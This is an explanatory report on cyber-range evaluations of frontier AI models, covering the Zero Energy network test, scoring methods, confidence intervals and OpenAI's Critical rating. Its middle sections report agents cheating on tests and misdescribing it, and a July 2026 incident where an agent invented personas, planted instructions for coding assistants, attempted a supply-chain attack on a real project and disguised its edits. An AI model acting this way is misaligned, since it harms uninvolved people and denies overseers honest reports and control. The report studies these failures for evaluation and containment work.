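Errors can also make a range harder than intended, such as when a crashed service blocks the only way through. Designers of a range with a planted path would notice this when they replayed the path. Zero Energy has no planted path, so the fault would look like good security, and AISI might have reported every failure as evidence about the model. Errors that make a range too easy tend to be found when an agent succeeds, because someone can read the record and see how it got in.

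### How the other conditions affected the result

Several other conditions made the task easier or harder than an attack on a real, well-protected company.

| Condition | Probable effect on the agent's task |
|---|---|
| Protection for login secrets switched off | Easier |
| Older security patches | Easier, if a route used a flaw that developers have since fixed |
| No security team | Easier |
| Small network | Easier, because there is less to search |
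| No real users or old, forgotten systems | Harder, because there are fewer mistakes to exploit |
| No cloud services | Could be either |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human help | Harder |

AISI switched off virtualization-based security because it didn't work well on the nested virtual machines that made up the range. This protection includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a Windows machine so that an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't easily steal them. Switching it off could have had a large effect, since intruders often move through a network with stolen credentials, or none if the successful routes didn't use any secrets that Credential Guard protects. AISI could check this for each route using the records of the runs, though an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

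The range's security patches dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that installs every fix immediately would have been harder to attack. But the agents had no internet access and couldn't look up flaws that developers had announced in the meantime, so the old patches probably helped them less than they would help an attacker who can search the web. Ten-week delays are also common enough for the test to be relevant, as the NCSC still has to urge organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

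The lack of a security team is probably more important. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system watched for warnings and responded to them. How much this helped the agents depends on how long they would have had to stay hidden. Suppose a security team had an independent 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would avoid being shut out 76% of the time, one as long as its median run 45%, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run 11%.

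By this measure, the newer model's speed matters much more against a defended network than it appears to on Zero Energy, where both models succeeded every time. But the true chance of detection is unknown. The agents received only the objective, with no instruction to avoid detection, and they might have worked more quietly if an alert could have ended the run. However, Irregular found no real improvement in evasion between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the AI attackers on defended ranges were often noisy.

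However, the range also lacks real users and old systems, which may make it harder to break into than a much larger network that has grown untidily over twenty years. People choose weak passwords and approve requests they shouldn't, and companies forget about machines that nobody maintains. An intruder at Alder Freight could look for all of these weaknesses, but Zero Energy's designers had kept them out.

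AISI points out that most organisations now depend on cloud services to manage accounts and detect attacks, so a company that runs everything on its own premises is unusual. Cloud services might have stopped the models, or they might have given them another way in. Their absence from the test limits which kinds of company the result applies to, but it isn't a good reason to adjust the success rate up or down.

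AISI also tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires an extra security check for wider access. These measures don't help against an attacker who bypasses them or uses an open-weight model of similar ability.

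### AISI's floor and the NCSC's cautions

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them, and the models' unfamiliar behaviour led AISI to believe that the models can do more than they showed. Even a perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability.

The description is fair for the network the models attacked, but less so for the hardened company AISI set out to simulate, because the router error and the missing protections may have raised the success rate. Until AISI fixes these problems and repeats the test, the twelve successes in twelve runs don't set a minimum for attacks from outside on a fully protected network.

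AISI is more cautious about real attacks. According to Mathur, its researchers write that an attacker would also need to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. CursDeGuvernare quotes AISI as saying that the findings show substantial progress but need a nuanced reading.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine. They don't show that a model could evade a capable security team either. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help.

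These statements are consistent because many companies are less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh noted that the range may have been better protected than many networks in use. An agent that gets through a strong network from the inside should also get through some weak ones, even if a good security team would stop it elsewhere. The NCSC says such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

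Haigh's claim includes a step that Zero Energy didn't test. To compromise a company without help, a model has to get in from the outside, and the router error meant that the agents never had to do this. Evidence for that part of the claim has to come from other tests, such as AgentCyberRange, where agents with older models had to gain their own initial access and sometimes did. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, so it should show how much each part of the attack contributes.

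Haigh also expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027, because AISI has found that open-weight models lag four to six months behind. If the lag holds, such a model would arrive between January and March, but AISI has warned that the lag it measured on earlier models is not a forecast. The NCSC's date is plausible, and its broader wording allows for a delay, but Zero Energy provides no evidence about the timing.

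### What "hardened" means

In September, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra was not capable enough to successfully attack "fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model broke into a hardened network in all of its completed runs. The difference can't be due to model progress, since both organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, or to internet access, since neither allowed it.

One explanation is that the two organisations tested different things. Many of Irregular's challenges involve a single product, such as a phone or a web browser, whose developers have spent years removing flaws. An attacker may have to defeat several of its protections in a fixed order, with no way around them. A company network contains many products, along with the accounts and settings that connect them. Even if each product is well protected, the attacker needs only one combination that the network's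 designers overlooked.

AISI's result is compatible with a model that fails against the best-protected products, as long as its routes went around them. Similarly, a bank vault's door can be as strong as its maker claimed, and a thief can still get in if the manager keeps the key in a drawer and the cleaner can open the office.

Irregular tested Astra on many targets, which indicates how widely its abilities apply, while AISI tested models repeatedly on one network, which indicates how reliably they could break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times on Zero Energy, but it might fail on a different hardened network, just as it failed on most of Irregular's hard challenges.

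Zero Energy was probably also less hardened than Irregular's phrase implies. It lacked a standard Windows protection and the latest patches, and nobody was monitoring it. OpenAI's experts had a similar problem with their incomplete copy of a browser, so they also had Astra attack the official release. AISI has not yet published an equivalent test on a version of Zero Energy with these gaps fixed.

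OpenAI's own standard adds a third use of the term. OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical, a level that Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across multiple "well-protected systems" without a human directing each step. Zero Energy supports the claim that the models can work without direction, but it offers less support for the rest of the description until AISI establishes which weaknesses the models used and whether the products' developers already knew about them.

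OpenAI's experts and Irregular reported different results on the best-protected individual products, under different limits. AISI's result is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether its network would withstand an intruder who is already inside, and Irregular's conclusion about hardened targets should not reassure that company.

Evaluators could avoid much of this confusion by listing the active protections, the age of the patches, the agent's starting position and whether anyone was monitoring the network. Readers could then check what "hardened" meant. Evaluators could also report which protections the agent defeated and which it bypassed, because a product's developers can judge how well their defences held only from the first group.

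## Agents that break the rules of the test

On Zero Energy, any route to the password hash counted as long as the agent stayed inside the simulated network. Agents in other tests have gone outside the limits evaluators set. Some looked up the answer or attacked the software that ran the test, and in July 2026 agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive real people unconnected to the exercise. Such cheating can inflate scores and harm outsiders.

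### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope for the task or forbidden by its rules. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a model that misunderstands the rules can also cheat. In a hacking test, the action alone often doesn't show whether the agent cheated, because the agent is supposed to break into things. For example, taking over the simulated database server at Alder Freight is part of the task, but taking over the machine that keeps the score is cheating, even if both require the same skill.

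AISI used an AI monitor to read the records of 475 runs per model on its cyber tasks. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, ranging from 37 (7.8%) for Claude Mythos Preview to 67 (14.1%) for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's ability.

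The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. Some tried several of these methods in one run.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning a model writes as it works is also unreliable. It often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

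AISI's staff therefore read the records by hand before they publish a capability score. To the best of their knowledge, cheating has not inflated any published result. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to spot cheating, which may decline as models find less obvious methods.

### How cheating changes a score

Even when evaluators catch every case of cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds without cheating in 50, fails in 30 and reaches the goal by cheating in 20.

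| How the evaluator treats cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| As success | 70 of 100 | 70% |

This choice had a much larger effect on METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the cheating attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. AISI calculated from METR's earlier results that time horizons doubled every 4.2 months, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at that rate.

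The time horizons of leading models depend on the few longest tasks in a suite, so if a model cheats mostly on those, a handful of attempts can determine the estimate.

Each way of scoring attempts in which the agent cheated has a weakness. Counting them as failures can understate the agent's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding them can overstate its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, because the remaining attempts are then the easier ones. Counting them as successes shows how often the agent can satisfy the verifier, which may have little to do with the skill the task was meant to test.

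Cheating on a hacking test could reasonably count for something, since criminals don't follow rules and breaking into the scoring system may take real skill. But finding a published solution doesn't show that skill. A single score can't distinguish these two kinds of cheating, so evaluators would do better to report successes achieved within the rules and describe the cheating separately. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, it would also help to publish all three estimates, because anyone who saw only one would think it was more precise than it is.

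### The incident of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts by seven models on two ranges, one of them new. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to get through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength with a real attacker's resources.

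AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who use it. If Alder Freight's delivery-note reader relied on a free component that a volunteer maintains, malicious code in that component could reach Alder Freight and everyone else who uses it.

An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub that was unrelated to the range. It invented several people, who vouched for the code and pressed the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages to real people and planted instructions meant for their AI coding assistants. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes and describes,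 the agent had found the project by searching for words related to the task and seems to have mistaken it for part of the exercise.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the outcome depended on one person's vigilance, and AISI says the agents narrowly failed in several cases. Its security team noticed the activity through general security monitoring on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Some of the activity had gone on for days because nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

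The table shows how the actions were spread across the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The number of actions is a poor measure of how often agents break the rules, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. The share of runs is a better measure, but even if the runs were independent, 9 in 43 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 35%. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, so a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten could easily have shown no misbehavior.

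The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent hadn't left anything behind. Software such as CAGE can clear the range after every attempt, but it can't remove what agents leave on the public internet.

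### Why the agents left the range

AISI says the agents did this to solve the challenge they were given, and that no one had told them to deceive anybody. It names several contributing causes.

In some runs, an error in the task prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within its scope. An agent that keeps trying under those conditions will end up trying things that are out of scope. This can't explain every case, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of scope.

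The rules also didn't say how the agents could use the internet. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone. AISI had expected them to download tools, and says that instructions on internet use had not seemed necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. A human tester hired to attack a copy of Alder Freight's network would know to leave strangers alone, but the incident shows that evaluators can't assume this of an agent.

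Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI's technical report also lists the disabled filters as a possible factor. The filters were supposed to block attacks, so switching them off removed a layer of protection while open internet access put real targets within reach.

Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI did isolate the agents from its own systems, and none tried to break out, but his criticism is fair because AISI had already seen a warning. Its cheating study describes an earlier test that was also unintentionally impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system and set off a security alert. AISI published the study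 on 21 July, four days before the incident began. It has since acknowledged that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

### Replaying the attack

AISI initially couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 had treated its targets as real people or as characters in the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the attack in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They stopped the record just before the agent submitted its malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that the scaffold had passed to it. Each edit added a piece of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let some copies of the model continue and asked others whether the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

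After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with the evidence from all 16 edits in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition might work better in the task's own instructions, where evaluators would normally put it, than in a summary that also contained the agent's plan to attack.

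Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

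Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been merely careless, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. Often, though, there was no argument to examine, because the models considered the possibility of harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

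In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% can't be compared with the 21% of original runs, because the replays began from a chosen point in the run that led to the attack. The comparison between models does suggest that not every capable agent would have done the same in that position.

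AISI had also built a simulated test of supply-chain attacks and run it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target. The headline combines these two findings, but the 29.2% figure seems to come from runs with the original instructions.

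Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because the reply was vague, it is hard to say whether Astra ignored a limit or misread one. A clear refusal would have been a better test.

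These simulations are safe, but they can't show how often a model would attack real people. A model that recognises a simulation may attack because it expects no harm, or hold back because it suspects its conduct is being tested, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still recommend that evaluators take attacks in simulations seriously, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated.

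### When an isolated test is not isolated

Several companies had test incidents in 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models got into real systems during cyber tests. In one of these, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. In a test at Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name happened to match the invented name of the target. Kumari mentions an incident with Meta's Muse Spark that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents.

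Anthropic's and Irregular's tests were supposed to be offline, and the instructions told the agents they had no internet access, but in both cases an error had left the connection open. This is in one way worse than AISI's arrangement, because an agent that has been told it is offline has a reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise, though that doesn't excuse what the agents did. Anthropic at first said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5, which had ignored strong evidence that the targets were real. In replays that made the evidence clearer, Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

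Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first scan for them covered about 141,000 records and missed a case from January 2026, which came to light only in August. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

### Containment as part of the design

Internet access makes a range more realistic. Real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up newly announced flaws, and an agent that can't may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop them. But internet access also lets the agent reach people who never agreed to take part.

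Evaluators can keep some of the benefit of an open internet connection without providing one, by installing common tools in advance or keeping a local copy of the software collections that agents are likely to need. A list of approved websites is a weaker solution. The supply-chain attempt took place largely on GitHub, an obvious place to look for tools, and a list that included GitHub would not have prevented it. Evaluators would also have to let agents download from the site while blocking them from creating accounts or posting anything.

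After the incident, AISI said it would add to its ranges the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had. It would also require staff to justify internet access each time, monitor runs as they happen, and check that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI has since stopped providing internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations offline.

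Live monitoring could have cut the incident from days to minutes, but its success depends on what the monitor checks. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 package incident because it also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests. A monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's account of where it is. The evaluator knows which addresses belong to the range and can stop the run if the agent tries to reach any other.

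AISI ran Zero Energy offline, and both Astra models still succeeded. If they had failed, it might have been because they lacked a tool or a piece of public information.

A range with no planted path needs containment more than most. It may have no solution, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. The agent also has to keep looking for routes that nobody foresaw, so the evaluator has to make sure none of them leads to the outside world.

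## Comparing scores across tests

A score depends on both the model and the test conditions, and those conditions differ widely. The table compares eight tests. A dash means the condition is unclear or doesn't apply.

| Condition | CyberGym | AnonVul | SWE-Test | AISI's narrow tasks | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange | FrontierCyber | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent is told | Description of a flaw | Neither the product's name nor the flaw | Branch to reach | Short problem to solve | Objective | Addresses to attack | System and objective | Objective only |
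| Starting position | Has the source code | Can use the application, and has its code in half the attempts | Has the source code | Varies | Inside the network, no login | Outside | Varies | Inside because of a fault, no login |
| Planted path | No, a known flaw | No, a known flaw | No, a branch that a fuzzer reached | Built-in solution | Yes | Yes, on the networks | No | No |
| Verifier | Crash before the fix but not after it | Forbidden result in the application | Program takes the branch | Hidden string | Steps along the path | Effect of the attack, or marker files | Hidden string | Administrator's password hash |
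| Unit of score | Flaws | Attempts | Branches | Attempts | Steps and full completions | Flaws or machines | Challenges | Full completions |
| Budget per attempt | Varies | 20 minutes and $5 | – | 2.5 or 50 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 150 or 500 actions, two hours | Varies | – |
| Scaffold | Varies | – | Claude Code and others | – | Simple | Usually the developer's own | – | – |
| Number of attempts | Usually one per flaw | One per flaw in each setting | One per branch in each mode | Usually five per task | 10 | 3 | – | 11 and 12 |
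| Human time | – | – | – | Measured or estimated | 20 hours, estimated | – | – | – |
| Defenders | None | None | None | None | None | Antivirus or an AI defender on some networks | The product's own protections | Automated protection only |
| Internet access | – | – | Yes | In some runs | – | Yes | No | No |
| Developer's safeguards | – | Some refusals | – | – | – | Some refusals | – | Off |

No two tests in the table have the same setup. AISI built both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and in practice the agent started inside the network in both. Even so, their defences and verifiers differ, and only one has a planted path.

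### GPT-5.5 on four tests

GPT-5.5 has scores from both AISI and the Fudan University team, and they range from 16.1% to 71.4%.

| Test | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert narrow tasks | 71.4% | Attempts that solved a short problem |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
| AgentCyberRange, web applications | 16.1% | Listed flaws found, averaged over three attempts |
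| AgentCyberRange, networks | 31.7% | Scored machines taken over, averaged over three attempts |

The 30% on The Last Ones and the 31.7% on AgentCyberRange's networks are close only by coincidence, because an attempt on AgentCyberRange earns credit for each scored machine the agent takes over, even if the attack is incomplete. In one attempt that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 took over machines in all three sections of a network but never finished the route, so the attempt would have scored zero if only complete attacks counted.

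Budgets may explain part of the gap between the narrow tasks and the web applications. AISI has allowed up to 50 million tokens for a single attempt at an expert task. On AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 used about 15 million tokens per web application, assuming the published cost figures count tokens, as they appear to. Each application has about seven flaws, so GPT-5.5 used roughly 2 million tokens per flaw. The two-hour time limit probably mattered little, because GPT-5.5 stopped after 28 minutes on average, when it either reached the cap of 150 actions or ended the attempt itself.

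The agent also has to search much more on a web application. A narrow task has one answer in a small space, but a web application may have several flaws spread across dozens of pages. GPT-5.5's web score doubled when it was told which pages contained flaws, with the same flaws and budget. Nobody has separately measured how much of the spread in scores comes from the other differences, including the starting position, the scaffold and the rule that only flaws on the verifier's list earn credit.

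If the four tests are ranked from easiest to hardest by GPT-5.5's scores, the order depends on how the evaluators count repeated attempts. By average score, AgentCyberRange's networks look slightly easier than The Last Ones. The Last Ones looks easier if one success in three attempts is enough. GPT-5.5's score on the networks then rises to 43.9%, while three independent attempts at The Last Ones, each with a 30% chance of success, would give a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of at least one completion.

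Model rankings can change even within the same test, depending on the number of attempts. In one attempt on AgentCyberRange's networks, Qwen-3.7-Max ranked second with 19.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth with 12.2%. Averaged over three attempts, Opus ranked second with 15.0% and Qwen third with 13.0%.

Ranking two tests by difficulty requires results from several models that took both under similar limits. Zero Energy and The Last Ones come closest to this. GPT-5.6 Sol did best in a comparison on The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls Zero Energy the institute's hardest range to date, and the evidence supports this. There is no similar evidence on whether Zero Energy is harder than FrontierCyber or AnonVul.

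### What ten attempts can show

Three completions in ten attempts don't mean that a model's true success rate is 30%. A model that succeeds 20% or 50% of the time could easily produce the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. If an agent succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the interval is:

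(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%.

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first count | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, later count | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
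| Newer Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The simplest textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails on the last two rows, where it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would complete all twelve runs about 7% of the time.

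Nor do ten failures in a row prove that a model can't succeed. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 28%.

The intervals for three and six completions overlap a good deal. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and chance alone divided their nine completions between them, a gap of at least three would appear 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 60%, researchers would need about 42 attempts with each model. A full attempt with a Claude Opus model cost about $85, so 42 would cost around $3,600. That is cheap compared with building a range, though the attempts would also take a lot of machine time.

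Large numbers of attempts can make a score look more precise than it is. GPT-5.5's 71.4% on expert tasks would fit 75 successes in 105 attempts, with an interval of 62–79%. But the agent probably attempted each of 21 tasks five times, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In the extreme case, all five attempts at a task always have the same result, so the four repeats add no information. The sample is then effectively 15 successes in 21 tasks, and the interval widens to 50–86%. The right interval for predicting GPT-5.5's score on new tasks of the same kind is probably between these two in width.

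AISI has released software for both problems. HiBayES is a statistical framework that accounts for groups in evaluation results, such as repeated attempts at the same task. The optstop tool keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### One network attacked twelve times

A Wilson interval covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes indicate that it would succeed at least 76% of the time on Zero Energy with the same router error and missing protections, but not what share of company networks it would break into.

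Suppose an agent can always break into half of all networks and never into the other half. If AISI happens to build a network the agent can break into, it will succeed in all twelve runs. Another thousand runs on that network would shrink the interval almost to nothing, but the agent would still fail on half of all other networks. Running the agent once on each of twelve networks would give a much better estimate of its success rate across networks. If AISI chose the twelve at random and the agent broke into them all, its average success rate across the networks AISI chose from would probably be at least 76%.

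AgentCyberRange shows how much results can vary between networks. The best agents took over nearly every machine on some of its eight networks but made no progress beyond the entry point on others. A team that tested the agents on only one of these networks might have wrongly concluded that they were excellent or useless, and repeating the test would have made the team more confident in that conclusion.

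Building twelve networks like Zero Energy would take a long time, since AISI spent five months on one. A faster option is to make several variants of one network, with different software versions, permissions and connections. An agent that breaks into every variant probably doesn't depend on one detail that happened to help it. The variants would still reflect the habits of the same designers, so results on them would be weaker evidence about other networks than results on independently built ranges.

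### How scores feed OpenAI's Critical rating

Companies use these tests to decide how carefully they should handle a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level of cyber ability. As OpenAI explained in August 2026, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them.
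- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The first condition resembles a vulnerability-discovery benchmark with exploitation added, and the second resembles a cyber range. Neither includes a number, and OpenAI doesn't define how many systems count as "many". No score on any of the eight tests automatically makes a model Critical, so the company has to judge whether its evidence matches the wording.

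In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. The best-known evidence, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, fits the first condition poorly because the flaws were already known. The later test on newer flaws fits a little better because Astra discovered two zero-days during it. The expert-supervised work fits best. According to OpenAI, Astra combined newly discovered flaws to escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. It also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system, which OpenAI says took less than 12 hours.

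Tests on one browser and one operating system are weak evidence about "many" systems. Irregular tested many more products but saw no success against a fully hardened one, so neither set of tests clearly shows success on many hardened targets. OpenAI's rating is still a reasonable precaution, because waiting for proof that a model can break into many critical systems would leave it under weaker controls in the meantime.

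AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on Zero Energy, is relevant to the second condition, though it came three months after the rating. The agents received only a goal, as the condition requires, but the runs did not show a complete attack from outside.

Which score matters depends on the decision it will inform. An average success rate helps to estimate how often an attack would work and what it would cost. One well-documented success on a hard target can be better evidence that a model has an ability at all than a high average on easier targets.

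Because of the rating, OpenAI placed stricter controls on Astra's development and release. It encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored its internal use, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. The decision to release the model then depended on different scores, which measure whether those safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

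Scores for how well models stay within their limits are just as hard to compare as scores for ability. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very difficult exploit tasks in a simulation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, Astra completed attacks more often than Sol. Both results can be correct because the two simulations offered different ways to misbehave. Anyone who saw only one would draw the wrong general conclusion about which model is safer. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

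The NCSC used the Zero Energy results for a different purpose in its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which appeared on the same day as AISI's results. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, who wrote the post, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Even without a precise success rate for real networks, this advice is reasonable if attackers' abilities have changed enough to justify another look, because a review costs little compared with a successful attack.

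### What happens on live systems

AISI calls its evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact. To check how well the evaluations predict that impact, researchers would need to compare models' test scores with their results on real systems. Some such results exist, but they don't yet establish how differences in scores translate to real systems.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre, June 2026) describes a month of work with AI models across nine government organisations. Teams met each week to search the government's public code for unknown flaws, with help from AISI and the NCSC. They recorded 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let outsiders run their own code. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings. The tokens cost £13,000, or about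 £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

These results show that AI models can help find serious flaws in code that real services depend on. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, since the teams read code and did not try to break into live networks. The 407 findings also can't be used as a success rate, because staff already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place against them, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

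The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". Its teams got their best results by giving models narrow jobs within a larger process. One team put each codebase through six stages, in which AI agents checked and challenged earlier conclusions, and a person then reviewed every line. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools, then gave the model the results as leads.

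The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many leading and nearly leading models perform similarly at scanning code. If that is right, a few points' difference on a benchmark is a poor guide to which model will help a security team most. But the account doesn't break the findings down by model, so readers can't check the conclusion. It also describes defensive work with experts on hand, and differences between models may matter more when an agent has to complete a long attack alone.

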